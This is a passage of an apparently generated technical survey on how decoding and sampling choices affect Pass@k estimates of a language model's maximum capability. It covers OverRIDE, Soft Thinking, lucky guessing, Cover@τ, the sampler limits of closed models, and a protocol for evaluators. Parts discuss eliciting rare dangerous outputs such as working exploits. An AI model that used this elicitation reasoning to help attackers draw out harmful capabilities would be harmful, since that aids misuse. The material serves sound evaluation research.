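| Base sampler | HumanEval, alone | HumanEval, with OverRIDE | MATH500, alone | MATH500, with OverRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 64.9 | 86.0 | 72.5 | 87.0 |
| Top-p, T = 0.6 | 81.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Top-p, T = 1.0 | 85.5 | 88.5 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| Min-p | 83.2 | 88.1 | 87.2 | 87.6 |

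OverRIDE's gain over greedy decoding looks large because, without OverRIDE, all ten greedy attempts are identical. On HumanEval, OverRIDE gained five points over top-p at a temperature of 0.6, but raising the temperature to 1.0 without OverRIDE gained 4.1. At a temperature of 1.0, OverRIDE's advantage is three points, or about five problems. On MATH500, the gains are about two problems out of 500. Qwen2.5-72B gained more, rising from 88.8% to 90.5%.

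Shi and Pan tested no reasoning models and stopped at ten attempts. The best λ was 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.4 for Mistral-7B. When Zeng and colleagues ran OverRIDE as a baseline on AIME with 16 attempts, it did worse than plain sampling for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it did slightly better on the 2025 problems and worse on the 2024 ones. Zeng and colleagues measure novelty in hidden states instead, arguing that a penalty on tokens can miss an attempt that repeats an old idea in new words.

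### Preferring solutions that stay uncertain for longer

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* adds a signal from the hidden states to power sampling. Its starting point, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding, is that in two mathematics models, the versions trained by reinforcement learning stayed uncertain until deeper layers than the base models did. The paper's hypothesis is that a base model's own solutions are more often right when the model becomes certain only in deeper layers.

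For each token, the method finds the first layer at which the entropy is 0.25 or less, checking every fourth layer in a 28-layer model. It divides that layer's number by the total and averages over all the tokens to get a depth D(x) between 0 and 1. The target distribution is

π(x) ∝ P(x)^α × exp(β × D(x))

with α = 4 and β = 5. Since D never exceeds 1, the depth term can multiply a solution's weight by at most e^5, or about 148. A solution that is 3.5 times as probable gets the same boost from the first term, so depth mostly decides between solutions of nearly equal probability.

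Depth alone is a weak guide to whether a solution is correct. A randomly chosen correct solution was deeper than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60% of the time. In one test, accuracy rose from 17% among the shallowest solutions to 41% among the deepest, but this pooled 16 solutions to each of 500 problems. Differences in difficulty between problems could explain the rise, as with log-probability in Zenn and Geiping's tests.

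The paper nevertheless reports higher accuracy than power sampling in all 12 combinations of model and test, with a median gain of about four points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the score rose from 74.8% to 76.7% on MATH500 and from 38.9% to 42.6% on GPQA. The standard error of a single score is about 1.9 points on MATH500 and 3.5 on GPQA, so the evidence for an improvement is the consistent direction of the gains rather than the size of any one.

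The paper says that it ran every method in the same software and trained its own GRPO models. But its scores for plain sampling, low temperature, power sampling and GRPO match Karan and Du's published figures to the last digit in all 24 cases where the two papers overlap. Separate runs would almost never agree that closely. If the baselines came from Karan and Du's paper, differences in software or prompts could explain some of the gain.

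The method keeps the full support, since the experiments used no truncation and the depth factor is always positive. But the scores are for single answers from base models, and the paper doesn't measure whether late certainty helps on problems a model rarely solves.

### Feeding back a mixture of tokens

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, avoid choosing a token at all while the model reasons. Each token has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network. Soft Thinking feeds in the average embedding, weighted by the next-token probabilities:

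next input = Σ p_i × e_i

where e_i is the embedding of token i. The hope is that one trace can then carry several lines of reasoning at once. Because the model never saw such mixtures in training, it can start repeating itself, so the method ends the reasoning after a long run of very confident steps. The model then writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also truncate, applying top-k and top-p to remove noise before averaging, so a token outside the kept set contributes nothing to the mixture.

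They report that Soft Thinking raised QwQ-32B's average Pass@1 on four benchmarks by 2.48 points, with traces about 12% shorter. About two thirds of that gain comes from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 76.9% to 83.3%, a difference of about two problems. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result for the same model, which averaged 82.4% on eight benchmarks with ordinary sampling and 80.1% with Soft Thinking. Two other models lost 3.8 and 6.4 points with Soft Thinking.

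The proposed explanation is that the model mostly follows the most likely token in the mixture, so Soft Thinking behaves much like greedy decoding. The model's predictions after a mixture were nearly identical to its predictions after the top token alone. In mixtures of 60% one token and 40% another, traces of both appeared in the first few layers, but the 40% token faded in the later ones.

That makes it a poor choice for repeated attempts, since the reasoning barely changes from one to the next. In Tan and colleagues' tests, it lowered average Pass@16 in all five models, from 77.4% to 63.0% for the DeepSeek distillation. To fix this, Wu and colleagues add random noise to the log-probabilities before forming each mixture. With that change, Pass@16 in the same tests averaged about half a point higher than with ordinary sampling, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. *SofT-GRPO*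 (2025), which trains models to reason with mixtures, notes that reasoning can degrade or repeat when a mixture is unlike anything in training.

### What an outside evaluator would need

None of these methods works through an interface that only accepts and returns text. The table lists what each one needs from the model and how much it slows generation.

| Method | Access needed | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
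| LED | hidden states from the last eight layers | 8% |
| ESamp | hidden states from the first and last layers, control of the logits | 1–4% |
| OverRIDE | last hidden state, a trainable addition to the output head | 6–8% |
| Depth-entropy guided sampling | hidden states from seven layers | 9% more time than power sampling |
| Soft Thinking | ability to feed in mixed embeddings | 34% |

The slowdowns come from different hardware and workloads, so they are only roughly comparable. The slowdown from depth-entropy guided sampling also adds to that of power sampling, which is much larger.

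Anyone with the weights can try these methods without retraining the model, but must change the software that runs it. For example, shi-rq's repository *OverRIDE* modifies vLLM's files and has separate branches for two vLLM versions. For a closed model, only the developer, or an evaluator with access to the hidden states, could use these methods.

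## From a Pass@k figure to an estimate of maximum capability

Suppose a model's Pass@1,000 is five points higher with plain sampling than with truncation. The extra points may come from real solutions that truncation was blocking, or from attempts with faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right number. Even real solutions are of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 1,000 attempts is correct.

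### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but in a fifth of its attempts it guesses, choosing with equal probability among 50 plausible whole numbers that include the right answer. Each attempt then has a 0.2 / 50 = 0.004 chance of being right by luck. Pass@1 on this problem is only 0.4%, but Pass@100 is 33% and Pass@1,000 is 98%. If ten problems on a 30-problem test are like this, luck adds about 0.1 percentage points to the test's Pass@1 and 33 points to its Pass@1,000.

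Truncation can also seem to hide a capability that the model never had, because it can reduce the number of lucky guesses. If truncation leads the model to guess in only a twentieth of its attempts, Pass@1,000 on these ten problems falls from 98% to 63%.

In an extreme case, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on computer-generated probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model solved every one. Guessing uniformly at random among those 30 values would solve 99% of the problems within 136 attempts, so the perfect score is no evidence that the model can do probability.

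Comparing how often the right and wrong answers appear helps to identify guessing. In the example with 50 candidates, each one should turn up about four times in 1,000 attempts. If the right answer also turns up four times, it looks like another guess. It would turn up ten or more times by luck on fewer than 1% of such problems. An evaluator can make this comparison without reading the traces, but it won't detect a model that narrows the options to two or three and then picks one at random.

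Guessing can't explain every case in which a base model overtakes its trained version at large k. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern on programming problems, where a random guess will almost never pass the tests.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought. It uses the standard Pass@k estimator but counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the final answer are right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On ordinary Pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every k on both AIME 2024 and AIME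 2025.

There were too many traces to read by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each one several times, and the researchers read some of the hardest cases themselves. In many of those cases, the base model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

The trained model had less of an advantage on the other three benchmarks. The base model already solved most of MATH500 and AMC23 with sound reasoning within a few attempts, and training did not improve results on Minerva. The evidence that Pass@K is misleading therefore comes mainly from 60 AIME problems and one pair of models.

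A large K also makes the judge's errors more likely to affect the result. Suppose a model gets a problem right by luck in ten of its 1,024 attempts, and the judge wrongly approves 5% of faulty traces. The chance that it approves at least one of the ten is about 40%. Requiring several approvals of the same trace helps, but less than it would if the judge's errors were independent. Wen and colleagues also require the reasoning to be complete, so a terse solution that skips a step can fail. That is reasonable for measuring the quality of reasoning, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can find the solution should probably accept the terse version.

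The reasoning behind correct answers still needs to be checked after training. After 180 steps of the paper's reinforcement learning run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly on nearly every attempt, but a substantial share of those correct answers still used flawed reasoning.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues take a different approach that needs no judge. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of attempts succeed. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of it:

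Pass@k = ∫ k × (1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. At k = 1,000, half the weight is on thresholds below 0.0007 and 95% is on thresholds below 0.003. Pass@1,000 therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds rather than on how often.

The Cover@τ scores are for versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with different algorithms. They are percentages, averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that weights whole sequences instead of single tokens, and KL-Cov adds a penalty meant to stop entropy from collapsing.

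| Training | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

GRPO and GSPO have nearly the same Pass@1, but GRPO solves more problems occasionally and GSPO solves more of them reliably.

A threshold of 0.2 is far too high for most safety testing. A model that writes a working exploit once in 200 attempts scores zero on that task, although 600 attempts would produce an exploit 95% of the time. A more useful threshold is about 1/k, where k is the number of attempts a realistic attacker could make, provided 1/k is above the guessing rate.

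On a second set of the probability problems, the untrained model's coverage had dropped sharply by the time τ reached 0.025, which is below the 0.033 success rate expected from guessing uniformly among 30 answers. We can't determine from success rates alone how many of the rare successes were luck, since a model can be confidently wrong most of the time and occasionally right for good reasons.

Checking reliably whether a problem's success rate reaches a low threshold also takes many attempts. With 100 attempts, a single success is enough to reach τ = 0.01, so a problem with a true rate of 0.003 will pass by chance 26% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, the same problem needs ten successes and passes about 0.1% of the time.

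### What a user without a verifier gets

Most people who run a model many times have no answer key, so they can't check which attempts are right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measures how much accuracy they lose as a result. In one set of published results, Llama-3.2-1B attempted each MATH500 problem 256 times at temperature 0.8 with top-p switched off. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%, and this second figure hardly changed after about 64 attempts. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, with 10,000 attempts per problem, the two figures were 100% and 87%.

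Voting accuracy levels off once the model's most common answer is clear. The right answer can win without a majority. Llama-3.2-1B got only 20% of the problems right in more than half of its attempts at each. More than half of its voting accuracy therefore came from problems where the right answer won with a minority of the votes because the wrong answers were scattered. Some of the 43-point gap on MATH500 may also come from lucky guesses, and a better selection method would not close that part of the gap.

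A user might instead submit several answers, or let a reward model choose. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analyses a user who generates N answers and may submit k of them. Submitting the k most common answers can fail however large N becomes, because k wrong answers may each be more common than the right one. Submitting the k answers with the highest reward-model scores can become less reliable as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to include a wrong answer with a high score. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong but gets the highest possible score, a batch of ten has a 1% chance of containing such an answer, and a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance.

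Their method discards answers that appear too rarely, then submits the k highest-scoring answers among the rest. The main term in its error bound is proportional to

√(ε² / (p × k))

where p is the probability that the model produces the right answer and ε² is the reward model's average squared error. If the right answer becomes ten times rarer, ε² has to be ten times smaller to keep the bound the same. So the solutions that plain sampling might add at large k are also the hardest ones for a user to pick out.

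Decoding settings could in principle raise the highest accuracy that voting can reach. Bay and Yearick predict that settings that spread out the answers will raise it. They have designed a test with at least 200 problems and 256 attempts per setting, but have not run it. Spreading out the answers helps only if the wrong answers scatter more than the right ones.

### When the raw maximum is the right quantity

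For tasks with a built-in verifier, such as programming against tests, formal proof or breaking into a system, Bay and Yearick agree that more samples continue to help as long as the model has any chance of success.

The appropriate k depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer loses only computing time, so Pass@10,000 may be realistic. If the target is a live system that locks after five failed logins, the relevant figure is closer to Pass@5. In a laboratory procedure, each failed attempt may take weeks and use up materials, so an attacker needs to know which answer to trust before acting on it. Pass@1 or voting accuracy is then a better guide than Pass@1,000.

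Harms in ordinary use occur without anyone selecting for them. If an AI agent deletes something important in one session out of a million, it will do so about ten times in ten million sessions. A developer would need about three million sessions without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

For this second kind of risk, the developer should test the model with the sampler that the product uses. Plain sampling might produce an action that the deployed sampler never can, while a stricter sampler might miss a real danger. Someone who deliberately misuses a model with downloadable weights can choose the sampler, so testing only with truncation isn't enough. Users of a closed model have to use the provider's sampler, but the provider may change it later, or someone may steal the weights.

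### How truncation gets in unnoticed

Evaluators often inherit truncation settings rather than choosing them. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind the published 2024 AIME scores of 21 open reasoning models. None of the scores is known to come from sampling without truncation. Fifteen used top-p, at either 0.95 or 0.8, five came from always taking the most probable token, and one had no reported settings.

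A baseline described as "plain" can still be truncated. In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) compare their decoding method with "plain decoding", which they define as sampling from the model as released. For Qwen3 in thinking mode, this means the recommended temperature of 0.6, top-k of 20 and top-p of 0.95. These settings are sensible for a study of shorter reasoning, but they truncate the model's token distribution.

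Default temperatures also vary. La Rosa found in July 2026 that the configuration file for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct specified 0.6, while llama.cpp defaulted to 0.8 and the documentation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces gave 1.0. Mistral's model pages suggested 0.15. At that temperature, a token that was ten times less likely than the top token becomes nearly five million times less likely than the top token. Top-p and min-p would then remove it if the software applied temperature before them.

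Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, varying temperature and top-p separately from 0 to 1. Single-attempt accuracy varied by up to 15% with temperature and up to 8% with top-p. Higher top-p generally gave better scores without increasing the variation between runs.

The 8% figure is weak evidence about the effect of switching from top-p 0.95 to plain sampling, because the range of top-p values starts at zero, where the sampler always takes the top token. Chance also accounts for part of the figure. On the 2024 AIME, scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. An average over ten runs therefore has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and eleven such averages would typically spread over nearly five points even if top-p had no effect. The largest spread among nine models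 would be wider still.

Hardware and software can change scores by similar amounts. The same small model's AIME score varied by up to 8% across five computing clusters with different graphics cards. An evaluator who compares a score from plain sampling on one machine with a published score from truncated sampling on another could easily mistake a hardware or software effect for an effect of truncation.

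### What closed models allow

Outside evaluators used to be able to set at least temperature and top-p on most commercial models, but the newer reasoning models give them less control. In 2025, Anthropic told users moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set only one of the two. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value.

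An ignored setting is harder to notice than one that causes an error. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns users in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Opus 4.7 ignores all three settings. Someone who ran the model there at five temperatures would get five sets of results from the same sampler, and any differences between them would be due to chance.

OpenAI has similar limits. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on its developer forum, a user lists what each model accepts and reports that reasoning models generally allow no sampling parameters. GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p only when its reasoning effort is set to "none", so an evaluator has to turn off the reasoning to control the sampler. GPT-5.4 provides log-probabilities under the same condition. An evaluator would need these to check whether truncation would remove any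 of the tokens in a known solution.

The reasoning is also harder to check. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the model always thinks before answering and by default returns its thinking as empty text. Opus 5 can return readable summaries of its thinking, but a summary may leave out the step that would reveal a guess. Opus 5.5 may refuse requests that push it to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer.

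An outside evaluator of these models can still draw as many attempts as the budget allows and plot Pass@k. The curve shows what users can reach with the product. It can't show whether the sampler truncates or whether the model would solve more problems without truncation, which only the provider can test.

Reasoning effort is the main remaining control, and its default can also change. Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium, so an evaluator who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting the effort would test the newer model at a lower level. Where capability matters more than cost, Anthropic advises trying maximum effort on Opus 5, starting with an output limit of at least 64,000 tokens.

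### Decoding compared with other ways to elicit

Sampling is only one part of elicitation. The other common methods are better prompts, tools, larger token budgets and fine-tuning, and some have much larger measured effects.

Fine-tuning had the largest effect in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further on reasoning traces derived from DeepSeek-R1, which produced s1.1-7B, raised its Pass@10 by 13.5 points on AIME 2024 and 10.4 points on AIME 2025. OpenThinker2, a more heavily trained model of the same size, averaged 53.0% on single attempts at the 2024 problems, compared with 12.3% for the original model. But traces from a stronger model can teach new methods as well as bring out old ones, so not all of this improvement is elicitation. Fine-tuning also requires access to the weights or a provider that offers it.

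By comparison, the best-supported gain from changing the decoder in a small reasoning-capable model was about three more AIME problems out of 30, with 64 attempts per problem and thinking switched off. Changing the decoder can also lower scores. When Luo and Chen blocked 17 words such as "wait" and "however" throughout the output, Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2025 fell by 14 points.

A prompt can reduce the compute each attempt needs. When Luo and Chen added one sentence telling Qwen3-32B to go straight to the answer, its reasoning on AIME 2025 became 28% shorter with no loss of accuracy. With the same total compute, an evaluator could make almost 40% more attempts.

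Changing the prompt may also help get around truncation. Suppose a useful idea begins with a token that has a probability of 2%, and top-p removes it. If the prompt includes that idea among others, the token's probability may rise to 30%, and top-p would then keep it. An evaluator who can't change the sampler could divide the attempts among several prompts, each with a different suggested approach. A success would then show what the model can do with a hint. Whether it should count towards the estimate of maximum capability depends on whether a realistic user could have supplied that hint.

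Token budgets cause simpler failures. Luo and Chen also ran Qwen3-32B as a programming agent that could run tests and make one repair. In 16–20% of turns, it used its whole thinking budget and wrote no program. A method that ended the thinking after 80% of the budget raised the pass rate by 4.5 points. A larger limit or an earlier stop would recover most of these lost attempts without a change of sampler. Larger budgets also helped AISI's cybersecurity agents, some of whose successes appeared only beyond ten million tokens.

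Tools change the task because a model that can run tests has a verifier during the attempt, so it can try several programs and submit the one that works. Some of the capability that appears only in Pass@k without tools then appears in Pass@1.

Almost all public evidence on truncation comes from small open models. La Rosa's largest model had 12 billion parameters, and Hochlehnert and colleagues varied temperature and top-p only in models of up to 7 billion. The gains from truncation shrank in larger models in several experiments, which may mean that larger models put less noise in the tail, but doesn't show that their tails contain more useful solutions.

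### A short protocol

The number of attempts needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know, so recommendations can seem to conflict. Bay and Yearick calculate that about two attempts per problem are enough to estimate average accuracy, after which the money is better spent on more problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on a small test such as AIME.

The table gives the standard error of the average score on a hypothetical test of 30 problems, where the average success rate is 50% and differences in difficulty between problems account for half of the variation between single attempts.

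| Attempts per problem | On these same 30 problems | On new problems of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 2 | 4.6 points | 7.9 points |
| 10 | 2.0 points | 6.8 points |

Ten runs help a lot when comparing two samplers on the same problems, but much less when predicting the score on new problems, because 30 problems are too few for that. Neither recommendation is meant for finding rare successes, which takes about 3/p attempts for a solution with success rate p.

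For a model with open weights, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Fix the settings.** Set temperature, top-p, top-k and min-p explicitly in every request, and turn off any other rule that the software applies. Save the model's configuration file and the software version.
2. **Set the token limit.** Raise it until few attempts run out of space, and record how many still do.
3. **Choose a temperature.** Tune it on separate problems of the same kind, at the number of attempts planned for the real test.
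4. **Compare samplers.** Run plain sampling and the developer's recommended truncation on the same problems and the same hardware. The four-condition experiment described earlier is the fuller version.
5. **Sample in stages.** Start with 100 attempts per problem in each condition. Continue up to 3/p only where a condition has no verified success, and keep the attempt number of each first success.
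6. **Check the rare successes.** Where only a few attempts are correct, compare their number with the frequency of the wrong answers, and read the traces.

The usual Pass@k estimator needs a fixed number of attempts, so it isn't valid when sampling stops early. The evaluator can instead use the attempt numbers kept in step 5 to report the share of problems first solved within k attempts. This estimate of Pass@k is noisier but unbiased.

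For a closed model, steps 3 and 4 are usually impossible. The evaluator can instead vary the prompt and the effort level, starting from the highest effort. Cost is then the main limit. Opus 5.5 charges $20 per million output tokens, or $10 for requests sent in batches. Anthropic bills for thinking tokens even when it doesn't return the text. Tan and colleagues measured an average of 12,300 tokens per attempt for a small Qwen3 model. At that length, 1,000 attempts at each of 100 problems would cost about $12,300 in batches. Hard problems at maximum effort could cost several times more.

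Hariri and colleagues argue that an evaluation tests the whole inference system, including the model, prompt, decoder, budget, stopping rule and verifier. A report should therefore give all of these, and write "unknown" for any sampling settings the provider hides. Along with the Pass@k curve, it should give the number of attempts and successes for each problem, so that readers can calculate Cover@τ at any threshold they choose. It should also give Pass@1 and, where answers can be compared, voting accuracy, to show what a user without a verifier would get.

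Hariri and colleagues also distinguish replaying a run exactly from reproducing its statistics. Getting the same text twice requires the same random seeds, software and numerical precision. For a claim about maximum capability, it is enough that another team can run the same procedure and find similar success rates. A problem solved once in 10,000 attempts doesn't meet that standard, because another 10,000 attempts would produce no solution 37% of the time even if the true success rate were exactly one in 10,000. The report should therefore include the one successful trace in full.
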